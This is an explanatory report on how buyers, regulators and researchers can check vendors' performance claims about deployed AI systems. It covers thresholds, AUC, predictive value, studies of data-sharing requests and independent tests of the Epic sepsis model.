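# Verifying what vendors and developers claim about deployed AI systems

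## What it takes to check a performance claim

Developers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and vendors sell them, though often one company does both. They often publish performance claims, which are statements about how accurate, effective or safe a system is. Examples include the share of tumours that a scan-reading program finds and the number of crashes per million miles. Buyers and regulators care about the deployed system, meaning the product in real use, with the version, settings and thresholds its users have. They usually cannot test a claim on their own, because the company holds the software and the test data.

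*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by people at OpenAI, Google and many universities and institutes, was an early statement of the problem. AI companies had by then published plenty of ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the companies kept to them. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft makers, which people trust because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety, not because of the makers' publicity. For AI, it calls for "verifiable claims", meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and that people can test against evidence. Many claims about AI were too vague to assess with the information that companies had made public.

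### The parts of a claim

A percentage looks precise enough to be false. Often it isn't, because the company has left out what the percentage is a percentage of.

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool for telling whether a person or an AI program had written a text, and claimed it was 98.3% accurate. In a 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, traced the figure to students in Norway who had trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had put their test results online. The 98.3% was their result for academic text, but Workado's customers mostly wrote marketing copy. When the students tested the same task on a mix of human and AI text from outside academia, their best accuracy was 74.5%, nearly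 24 points lower.

The choice of measure also matters, and even a regulator correcting a misleading number can confuse one measure with another. On non-academic text, the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. An FTC press release of April 2025 called this an "accuracy rate" of 53% and quoted an official who said the product did no better than a coin toss. That understates the model's performance, because a coin toss would classify about half of all texts correctly, including human-written ones, while the complaint puts the model's best overall accuracy at 74.5%. The complaint limits the coin-toss comparison to AI-written text.

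Version and settings can change a score just as much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, tested language models with different budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes while working on a problem. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt; the study allowed 5 million. It also let the models submit answers repeatedly. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual budget, though the extra tokens helped less on others. One model can therefore have several valid scores on the same test, and a comparison between two models means little unless both had the same budget.

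Checking a performance claim requires deciding what counts as a correct result. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. For the other 48, whether a program is "right" depends partly on whose label the tester uses. Automatic scoring can also mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through other software. One scorer checked the form of the answer but not whether it was true, so a fabricated set of records scored as high as the correct set. Seven different models also submitted identical output because the software around them had made the decisions that mattered, so a buyer couldn't use the scores to tell which model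 was better.

Most detectors also need a threshold. The system computes a score for each case, and someone picks the score at which it raises an alert. Two measures describe the result:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone.

Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so a vendor can improve either figure by worsening the other, without changing the model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which doctors can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one.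 Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, which means accepting up to three for every two. Statistics can't determine the right threshold, because it depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than unnecessary surgery.

Many developers report the AUC, or "area under the curve", to avoid choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91 in a test on 894 women. But the AUC depends only on ranking, so no AUC is high enough to guarantee that a model is useful. If someone divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, its AUC would still be 0.91, but doctors following the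 usual threshold would recommend advanced surgery to nobody.

The remaining part is the comparison, which could be with a rival product, the staff who did the job before, or doing nothing.

Medical researchers have turned much of this into a checklist. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people before publishing *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Researchers who follow it should report the software version, the reason for the cut-off, and whether they chose the cut-off before or after seeing the results. They should also report who labelled the data and whether the test set matches the population in which doctors will use the product. The same information is useful for checking claims in a sales brochure.

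### Why a 97% detector can be wrong three times out of four

Suppose a hospital or a stadium screens 10,000 people with a detector that has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and 100 of those people have the condition it looks for. The detector finds 97 of the 100 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,900, which is 297 people. Of the 394 alerts, 97 are correct, or about one in four.

This share of correct alerts is the positive predictive value. *Accurate and robust genomic prediction of celiac disease using statistical learning* (2013) gives the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of people who have the condition:

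PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same detector and the same 10,000 people, only the prevalence changes in this table:

| People with the condition | Correct alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | about 10 | about 300 | 3% |
| 100 (1%) | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 970 | 270 | 78% |
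| 5,000 (50%) | 4,850 | 150 | 97% |

A developer who tests on a sample split evenly between cases and non-cases can truthfully report that 97% of alerts were correct. For a customer whose cases are rare, a much smaller share of alerts will be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't show this drop, because the detector classifies 97% of people correctly in every row. At 1% prevalence, a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99% of people correctly.

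In real tests, too, the positive predictive value, or the share of positive results that are correct, falls as the condition becomes rarer. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot...* compared blood tests for glanders, an infectious disease of horses. In the study's samples, 7.9% of the animals were infected, far more than in natural populations. For the complement fixation test, the researchers calculated a positive predictive value of 45.4% at a prevalence of 3%, and 2.6% at 0.1%.

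*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same when only the ratio of cases to non-cases changes, because sensitivity is calculated from cases alone and specificity from non-cases alone. In practice, the ratio seldom changes by itself. Van Calster and colleagues report on ovarian-cancer models tested in specialist cancer centres, where 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, and in other centres, where 10% did. The two groups of centres also saw different kinds of patients, and the AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 in the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

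### What a clean record can show

A company will often claim that its system is safe because it has made no errors so far. How strongly that record supports the claim depends on how many cases the company tried.

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At any higher error rate, *n* cases without an error would happen less than 5% of the time. A thousand error-free cases are therefore compatible with an error rate as high as one in 333. To support a claim of "fewer than one error in 100,000", a company needs about 300,000 error-free cases, or about 474,000 cases in total if one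 error turns up.

Drug-safety researchers have used the rule for decades; *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in medical journals to 1975. The rule gives an upper bound, which shouldn't be used as an estimate, because a small trial yields a high bound even for a harmless drug. It also makes two assumptions that a vendor can easily violate. The first is that the cases are independent, and ten thousand frames from one video are nowhere near ten thousand independent cases. The second is that someone looked for the events being counted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how thorough the search was.

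### Reproduction, replication and monitoring

People use "checking" for three different activities. Reproduction means repeating the original analysis on the original data. It catches mistakes in the code or arithmetic and takes little work if the developer hands over the files, but it won't reveal a flaw in the data. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays. On held-back images from the same collection, it had an AUC of 0.78, and anyone who reran that test would presumably get the same result. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The model seems to have learned much more about how hospitals handle suspected fractures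 than about bones.

Independent replication is a new test of the same claim, usually on new data, by people the developer does not control. For a predictive model, testing on people or places that played no part in building it is called external validation. An external validation is not always independent, because the developer can run it and choose which hospital to report. Performance can fall substantially in external validation. For 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 at external validation. About a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. A good result at one site therefore does not establish how a model will perform elsewhere or later. Buyers should also be wary of the word "validated", which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls ill defined and inconsistently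 used.

Monitoring in use means following the deployed system over time. For example, researchers followed EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so anyone watching only that figure would have missed the growing error in its predictions. Monitoring can also make a system look less accurate than it is, because a correct warning that leads doctors to save a patient will look like a false alarm in the records.

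### What a checker needs, and why companies refuse

Checking a performance claim requires access to the system, to suitable cases, and sometimes to the company's internal records. The checker needs the version that customers use, the competence to test it, independence from the company, and the freedom to publish any result. If any of these is missing, the check can go wrong unnoticed. For instance, if the checker can't publish freely, the public may hear only about the tests that the product passed.

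*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of leading AI companies still relied on public information and public products. When developers gave assessors more access, they usually did so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw, and the developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. It also proposes that audit findings lapse when the system changes, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

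Companies give four main reasons for refusing outside testing: it might expose trade secrets, the data may contain personal information such as patient records, details of a system's weaknesses could help people misuse it, and audits cost money. Brundage and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked for AI companies, accepted the concerns about secrecy as justified but warned that they could become a motive for evading scrutiny. Other industries handle these concerns with strict terms, under which financial auditors and penetration testers, who break into computer systems at the owner's request, routinely see confidential material. Cost is harder to resolve, because somebody has to pay, and an auditor who depends on the audited company for income has a reason to be lenient. But none of the four reasons justifies withholding the basic facts of a claim. A company can state which version it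 tested, at what threshold and on how many cases, without revealing code or patients' names.

Several mechanisms are meant to give outsiders evidence. The least binding is a promise to share data with researchers who ask. A customer with its own records, such as a hospital, can replicate the vendor's test on them. Laboratories can run competing products on the same cases, preferably with sealed test data, which developers never see and so cannot tune their systems to. A register is a public list of systems with prescribed information about each. In procurement, the buyer can make testing or access to data a condition of the contract. Under compulsory disclosure, the law requires companies to publish audits or report accidents. Structured access lets approved outsiders use a system in a controlled way or see confidential evidence under agreed terms. Those terms may include a redaction right,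 which lets the company remove information from the reviewer's report before publication. Attestation provides cryptographic evidence that particular software ran on particular hardware, which can help establish which version of a system was running.

Regulators can use advertising law to act on a claim after it has reached customers. Under the FTC's order against Workado, which became final in 2025, the company may advertise the effectiveness of its AI detectors only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence and, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), describe it on the product's web page no later than a day after making the claim.

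## Data promised "on request": what happened when researchers asked

Promising to share data with anyone who asks is easy. Medical research is a good field for checking whether researchers keep that promise, because many medical journals require authors to state whether other researchers can have their data. Thousands of authors have therefore made the promise in writing, and anyone can test it by sending an email.

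For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica and colleagues (2022) examined 3,556 articles from January 2019 in 333 open-access journals. In 1,792 of the articles, the authors had said they were willing to share their data. The team asked all 1,792 for it and got 254 replies. Only 123 authors, about 7%, sent data in a usable form, according to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*. The other 1,669 declined or never answered. The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022) lists some of the explanations the team received: no consent or ethics approval for sharing, authors who had moved on, and data that nobody could find.

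Gabelica and colleagues concluded that authors who promise data are no more likely to supply it than authors who promise nothing. Their survey can't show this, because they wrote only to authors who had promised data.

*Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined 105 studies covering more than two million medical articles. Where authors had offered data on request, between 0% and 100% of them supplied it, depending on the study. Where they had said nothing about availability, the range was 0% to 30%, and where they had said the data were unavailable, nobody supplied any. Authors who promise data may therefore be more likely to supply it, but the ranges are too wide to tell how much more likely. Among all authors, whether or not they had promised anything, between 0% and 37% of requests for data succeeded, as did between 0% and 23% of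 requests for code.

The same review found that about 8% of articles from 2016 to 2021 declared that their data were public, but only 2% had data that a reader could get immediately. The share of articles declaring public data rose from an estimated 4% in 2014 to 9% in 2020, with no clear rise in actual sharing. The evidence has weaknesses, since Hamilton and colleagues judged only eight of the 105 studies to be at low risk of bias. Of 114 eligible studies of data sharing, 44 had not posted their complete data, so the team had to ask for it and got what it needed for 20 of them.

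Two studies from 2025 found much the same. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors who had offered data on request, and 137 replied. Of these, 43 said they were able or willing to share, 49 said they would share under certain conditions, and 26 refused. The paper's abstract wrongly reports that 31% of authors "ultimately provided access". The 43 were 31% of those who replied but 10% of those emailed, and nobody had provided data, because the email asked only whether and when authors could share it. The study measured willingness to share, and in Gabelica's survey about half of those who replied sent no usable data.

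For *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* (2025), Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues wrote to 118 authors of systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies, to ask for their files. The request should have been easy to meet, since the files needed to contain only summary figures from those studies, not patient records. Twenty-two authors supplied data or code, after 37 days on average.

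### Trained AI models

With AI, the data alone is often not enough. To test a model on new patients, a researcher needs the model itself, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The training code is not enough either, because rerunning it on different data produces a different model.

*Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for the models behind 268 papers that five leading radiology journals published in 2022. The researchers counted a model as available if its authors had released enough for someone else to run it on new cases. They found 107 available, but most of these were traditional statistical models, which an author can share by printing a formula. Of the 113 deep-learning models, the kind used in most modern image-reading software, 13 were available.

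Another team had offered its deep-learning model on request. When Lee and colleagues wrote, the team answered readily but required a signed agreement limiting how they could use the model, so they did not count it as available. That seems strict, since such agreements are a normal part of structured access, but counting it would only have raised the total to 14.

Journal rules increased sharing, but only of the items they covered. The journal *Radiology* required authors to disclose their code, and 14 of its 21 deep-learning papers did so. It did not require the trained model, and only two of the 21 supplied one. Lee and colleagues did not try to run the code or models, so the number of working models may be lower still. They suspect that stricter rules would drive some developers with commercial interests to publish outside peer-reviewed journals. As a compromise, they suggest a web page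 where outsiders can submit cases and see the model's output without receiving the model.

### Rules, repositories and legal rights

Most journal rules on data require very little. Since July 2018, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required reports of clinical trials to include a data sharing statement, but authors may state that they won't share. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials from before this policy with 65 from after it. None of the earlier trials had a statement and 11 of the later ones did, but the researchers could obtain data for two trials in each group. Five of the later trials offered data on request, and the researchers got no reply about any of them.

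A promise to put data in a named repository, an archive that stores data and controls access to it, is more specific than a promise to share it on request. In *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals and found 89 with a statement that their data would be in a repository. By April 2020, the data from 17 were there. Many of the rest were waiting for an embargo to end or for a regulator to approve the product, so some of their data may have been added later.

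*The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* go further and make data sharing a condition of publishing a trial. In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) requested data from all 37 trials that the rule covered and got usable data for 17, or 46%. They had decided beforehand that an effective policy would produce more than 80%. Still, 46% is far better than 7%, and half of the datasets they received arrived within four days. It also looks like progress since *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, in which Savage and Vickers (2009) asked ten authors in two journals with such rules for their data and got one dataset. Four authors refused, and all four refused again after a reminder that the journal required them to share.

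A *PLOS Medicine* paper quoted in Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* describes monitoring at most journals as "almost non-existent".

Most of the authors in these studies were academics, but drug companies are a closer match for AI vendors because they sell the product that the data describe. In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 62 of the main studies behind medicines that the EU approved between 2017 and 2019. Unlike its American counterpart, the European Medicines Agency does not rerun companies' analyses, so outside researchers are the only independent check. The team asked 40 sponsors for the patient-level data and received it for 10 studies, after a median of 253 days, partly because of delays from the team's own lawyers.

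An analyst who had not seen the published results reran all ten studies from their protocols and reached the same conclusions, though for five he first had to consult the company's own analysis plan. The team also compared the papers with the protocols. In one trial of the antidepressant esketamine, the higher dose had failed, and under the protocol the company should not have gone on to test the lower dose. The paper reported the lower dose anyway and called the study supportive evidence.

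Of the 52 studies whose data never arrived, 40 belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy on their websites. The most common reason for not sharing was that part of the study was still running (13 studies), followed by confidentiality (nine). Pfizer refused one request for lack of scientific merit. Siebert and colleagues had anticipated that objection, so they had a journal peer-review their plan before they requested any data.

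Companies can also have a managed repository handle requests. One of the largest, Vivli, lists 8,711 studies from 59 contributors, mostly drug companies. By October 2026, it had received 2,233 requests, of which 1,054 had been approved and 281 refused. Researchers had withdrawn another 865, but the figures don't show how many lost patience and how many no longer needed the data. In a parallel project, Siebert's team had much more success with repositories, obtaining agreement to share 90% of the 62 studies it sampled from Vivli and two similar platforms. But companies choose which studies to list, so the 90% applies only to studies they had already decided to make available.

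Companies on Vivli still decide whether to grant a request, but Vivli publishes a list of refusals that gives the company, the project and the reason. AbbVie turned down a project on inflammatory bowel disease, citing a possible conflict of interest and "a potential competitive risk". Regeneron and Bristol Myers Squibb refused some of the data for a project to re-analyse major cancer trials. Regeneron said its policy did not cover the request, and Bristol Myers Squibb cited ongoing regulatory work.

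The EU has gone furthest, by giving researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the company for public data, such as posts. Since October 2025, they have also been able to request internal data through a national regulator, which vets them and decides whether the company must comply. The research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to elections. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

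The European Commission has enforced the right to public data, though slowly. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. In December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law does not cover companies that sell software to hospitals or police forces but run no large platform. Unlike journals and Vivli, however, it takes the decision on whether to share internal data away from the companies it does cover.

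### What a failed request tells you

Most of the thousands of people behind these numbers did not refuse to let anyone check their work. In three of the four studies below, the great majority never replied. *Expanding the data Ark*, the one study not yet mentioned, was an attempt to make public the data behind highly cited social science papers.

| Study | Requests that failed | No reply | Replied, but supplied no usable data |
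|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,669 | 1,538 | 131 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 96 | 83, plus 8 undeliverable emails | 5 |
| *Expanding the data Ark* | 117 | 93 | 24 |
| Naudet and colleagues | 20 | 7 | 13 |

An author may not reply because the email went to an old address or a spam folder, or because the one person who understood the files has left. Authors failed to reply much less often in Naudet's study, where the journals required data sharing. They were more likely to answer and then refuse, stall or ask for money. One team wanted £607 to prepare its data.

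Some authors can't legally share. Archer and colleagues point to European data protection law, which limits the reuse of patient data beyond its original purpose. Of the 49 authors in their survey who set conditions for sharing, 26 cited ethical or legal restrictions. Hamilton and colleagues found that researchers with human data were less than half as likely to share as those without. Companies on Vivli often cite legal, contractual or consent restrictions, and Roche does so dozens of times. Yet privacy came up for only one of the 52 studies whose data Siebert's team failed to get, and nobody mentioned it to Naudet's team.

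Companies can also share data with safeguards. For three of Siebert's ten studies, the researchers analysed the data through a remote desktop while the company watched. Removing identifying details is another safeguard, but in two diabetes trials it removed the patients' body weights, so the team could not check the results on weight loss.

*Willingness to Share Research Data* examined 49 psychology papers whose authors had been asked for their data and had shared at least some of it in 21 cases. It recalculated the results that the papers presented as statistically significant. About 6% were misreported in the papers without shared data, compared with about 2% in the others. Concealment could explain the difference, but so could poor record-keeping, because an author with messy records is more likely to make mistakes and also more likely to have lost the file.

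All ten studies for which Siebert and colleagues obtained data were reproduced, as were 14 of Naudet's 17, and two more of Naudet's supported the same conclusion despite errors. These results don't show whether the unshared studies would also reproduce, because anyone who knew of a serious mistake had a good reason not to share. Siebert and colleagues report that 16% of their sample was reproduced, counting every missing dataset as a failure. A reader could mistake this to mean that 84% of the trials were wrong, when nobody outside the companies had been able to check them.

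### From researchers to AI vendors

None of these percentages predicts how often an AI vendor would keep its word. An academic loses little by ignoring a request and may have no staff to handle it, whereas a vendor has staff and risks losing a sale if the request comes from a customer. But a vendor also has rivals who would like to see its data, and an unfavourable result would hurt its business. The drug companies also had staff and commercial reasons to withhold data, and Siebert's team got data for 16% of the studies it asked about. That is the nearest figure available, but drug companies have long experience of regulators demanding trial data, and AI vendors may keep less orderly records.

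A policy on a website is poor evidence that anyone will receive data, and the same caution applies to AI companies' voluntary commitments to give outsiders access. A buyer who wants to check a performance claim should get the evidence before signing or write a deadline into the contract. The contract should also name what the vendor has to supply, since papers in *Radiology* mostly came with the code that the journal required but not the model, which was optional. If a vendor fails to answer, the claim remains unchecked, but that doesn't show it is false.

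Vendors can also make some claims checkable without answering requests. Only 22 of the authors Nguyen and colleagues contacted sent anything, but the team still fully reproduced 104 of 121 analyses, mostly because the articles already included the numbers for each study. For each test site, an AI vendor could publish the threshold, the number of cases and non-cases, and how many of each the system flagged. Outsiders could then recalculate the system's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value.

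## The Epic sepsis model: a hospital tests its vendor's figure

A hospital that runs a vendor's prediction software can test it without asking anyone for data, because its own records contain both the predictions and the patients' outcomes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model based on such records. The model, one of the most widely installed AI tools in American hospitals, did much worse than its vendor had reported.

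Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and the US government judges hospitals partly on their sepsis rates. Patients need treatment quickly, but doctors often can't be sure someone has sepsis until later.

The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes using their electronic record, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up items from the record using fixed weights. Epic Systems built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model came as part of Epic's main product, the electronic record itself, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021.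 Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### What Michigan found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

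The researchers also looked at what would happen if staff got an alert at a score of 6 or more, which is within the range Epic recommended. The model would have flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Those percentages are enough to rebuild the full table, give or take some rounding:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,080 | 6,920 |
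| No alert | 1,710 | 29,820 | 31,530 |
| Total | 2,550 | 35,900 | 38,450 |

Sensitivity is 840 out of 2,550, or 33%. The positive predictive value is 840 out of 6,920, or 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did nearly twice as well on both measures as a program that flagged 18% of patients at random, which would have caught 18% of the cases and been correct in about 7% of its alerts.

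Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that a hospital does before using the model. It also said that their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one.

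A higher alert threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than two-thirds of the sepsis cases. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which covers every threshold.

Epic's better argument was that the model should find patients whom doctors overlook. Epic read the study as showing that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That's a real benefit if staff act on the alerts, but the model would have found only one such patient for every 38 alerts.

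### When does sepsis start?

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may never get the billing code, in which case missing it doesn't count against the model. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. In Singh's view, this trained the model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Michigan used a definition closer to those of Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

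The best evidence on definitions comes from a test of Epic's revised model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern US. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked the same scores from 198,494 hospital visits against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's. The Medicare-based definition gave the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3 (7% versus 11%), because fewer than half as many patients met it.

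Timing can matter even more. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise at 2:15. If the patient doesn't meet the formal definition of sepsis until lab results arrive at 5:00, a test will count this as a warning almost three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), whose results Dutta and colleagues summarise, measured this effect in the original model. Its AUC was 0.62, close to Michigan's 0.63, but fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they kept only the predictions made before treatment began. The Michigan team had tried to exclude scores made after a clinician had stepped in, but its figure may still partly reflect doctors' actions.

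The gap between Epic's and Michigan's AUCs was 0.13 to 0.20. Changing the definition of sepsis moved the revised model's AUC by 0.09, and changing the timing moved the original's by 0.15, so together they could account for the whole gap. Cull and colleagues (2023) also tested the original model using diagnosis codes, much as Epic had, and got 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But they studied different patients, which also affects the AUC. Under a single definition, the original model's AUC later ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. To find out how much each factor contributed, someone would have to apply Epic's definition to Michigan's patients.

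Differences in how sepsis was defined and when predictions were counted probably explain most of the gap between Epic's figure and the hospital's. Epic therefore probably didn't make up its figure, but that doesn't make the figure useful to a hospital, which wants a warning before its doctors have noticed the sepsis.

### Later tests and the revised model

Epic released a revised version in 2022. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own past patients. The main tests of both versions gave these AUCs:

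| Test | Definition of sepsis | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | Based on Medicare's | 0.63 | |
| Cull and colleagues, 2023 | Diagnosis codes | 0.83 | |
| Kamran and colleagues, 2024 | CDC and Medicare combined | 0.62 (0.47 before treatment) | |
| Currey and Tarabichi, 2025, one emergency department | Sepsis-3 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
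| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | Three definitions | | 0.85–0.94 |

The four-system test is the largest. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. Singh was on this team too. The revised model beat the original at every site, and its results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

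Most of its alerts were still false. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, and between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply copy another's setting. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

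The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Few tools could have given useful warning of sepsis that begins within an hour of arrival, but a hospital should know that the figure excludes these patients.

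The results also depend on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores. Most of these AUCs use one result per stay, usually based on the patient's highest score, but a nurse sees one score at a time. The four-system team also assessed each score separately, by whether sepsis began within the next four hours. The AUC then ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many researchers nevertheless test such models per patient.

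Staff in the four-system study could see the alerts, which may have led them to order more of the tests and antibiotics that define sepsis, and so made the model look better. At Mass General Brigham, staff could not see the scores, and the AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3 was just as good. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all visits, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. Cutting off the predictions at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference, but cutting them off at the first lactate test, another common sign that doctors suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless write that performance did not fall significantly when they kept only predictions from before doctors suspected sepsis.

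By 2026 there was good evidence for Epic's claim about the revised model's AUC, at least at large health systems that had trained it on their own patients. There was very little evidence that either version saves lives. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after alerts began, but they compared patients from before and after the change and used billing codes to identify those with sepsis. If the alerts made staff look harder for sepsis and find more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if nobody's treatment had changed.

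In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version.

Epic's figures for other models have also looked better than the results of outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled studies of five of Epic's original models, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments. Overall, the AUCs were lower than those Epic had reported and varied widely between hospitals.

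### How many hospitals could do this?

Michigan could test the model without Epic's code or training data because the hospital's records contained the model's scores and showed who had received antibiotics, whose organs had failed and who had died. The hospital also had researchers who could use those records to define sepsis and were free to publish an unwelcome result.

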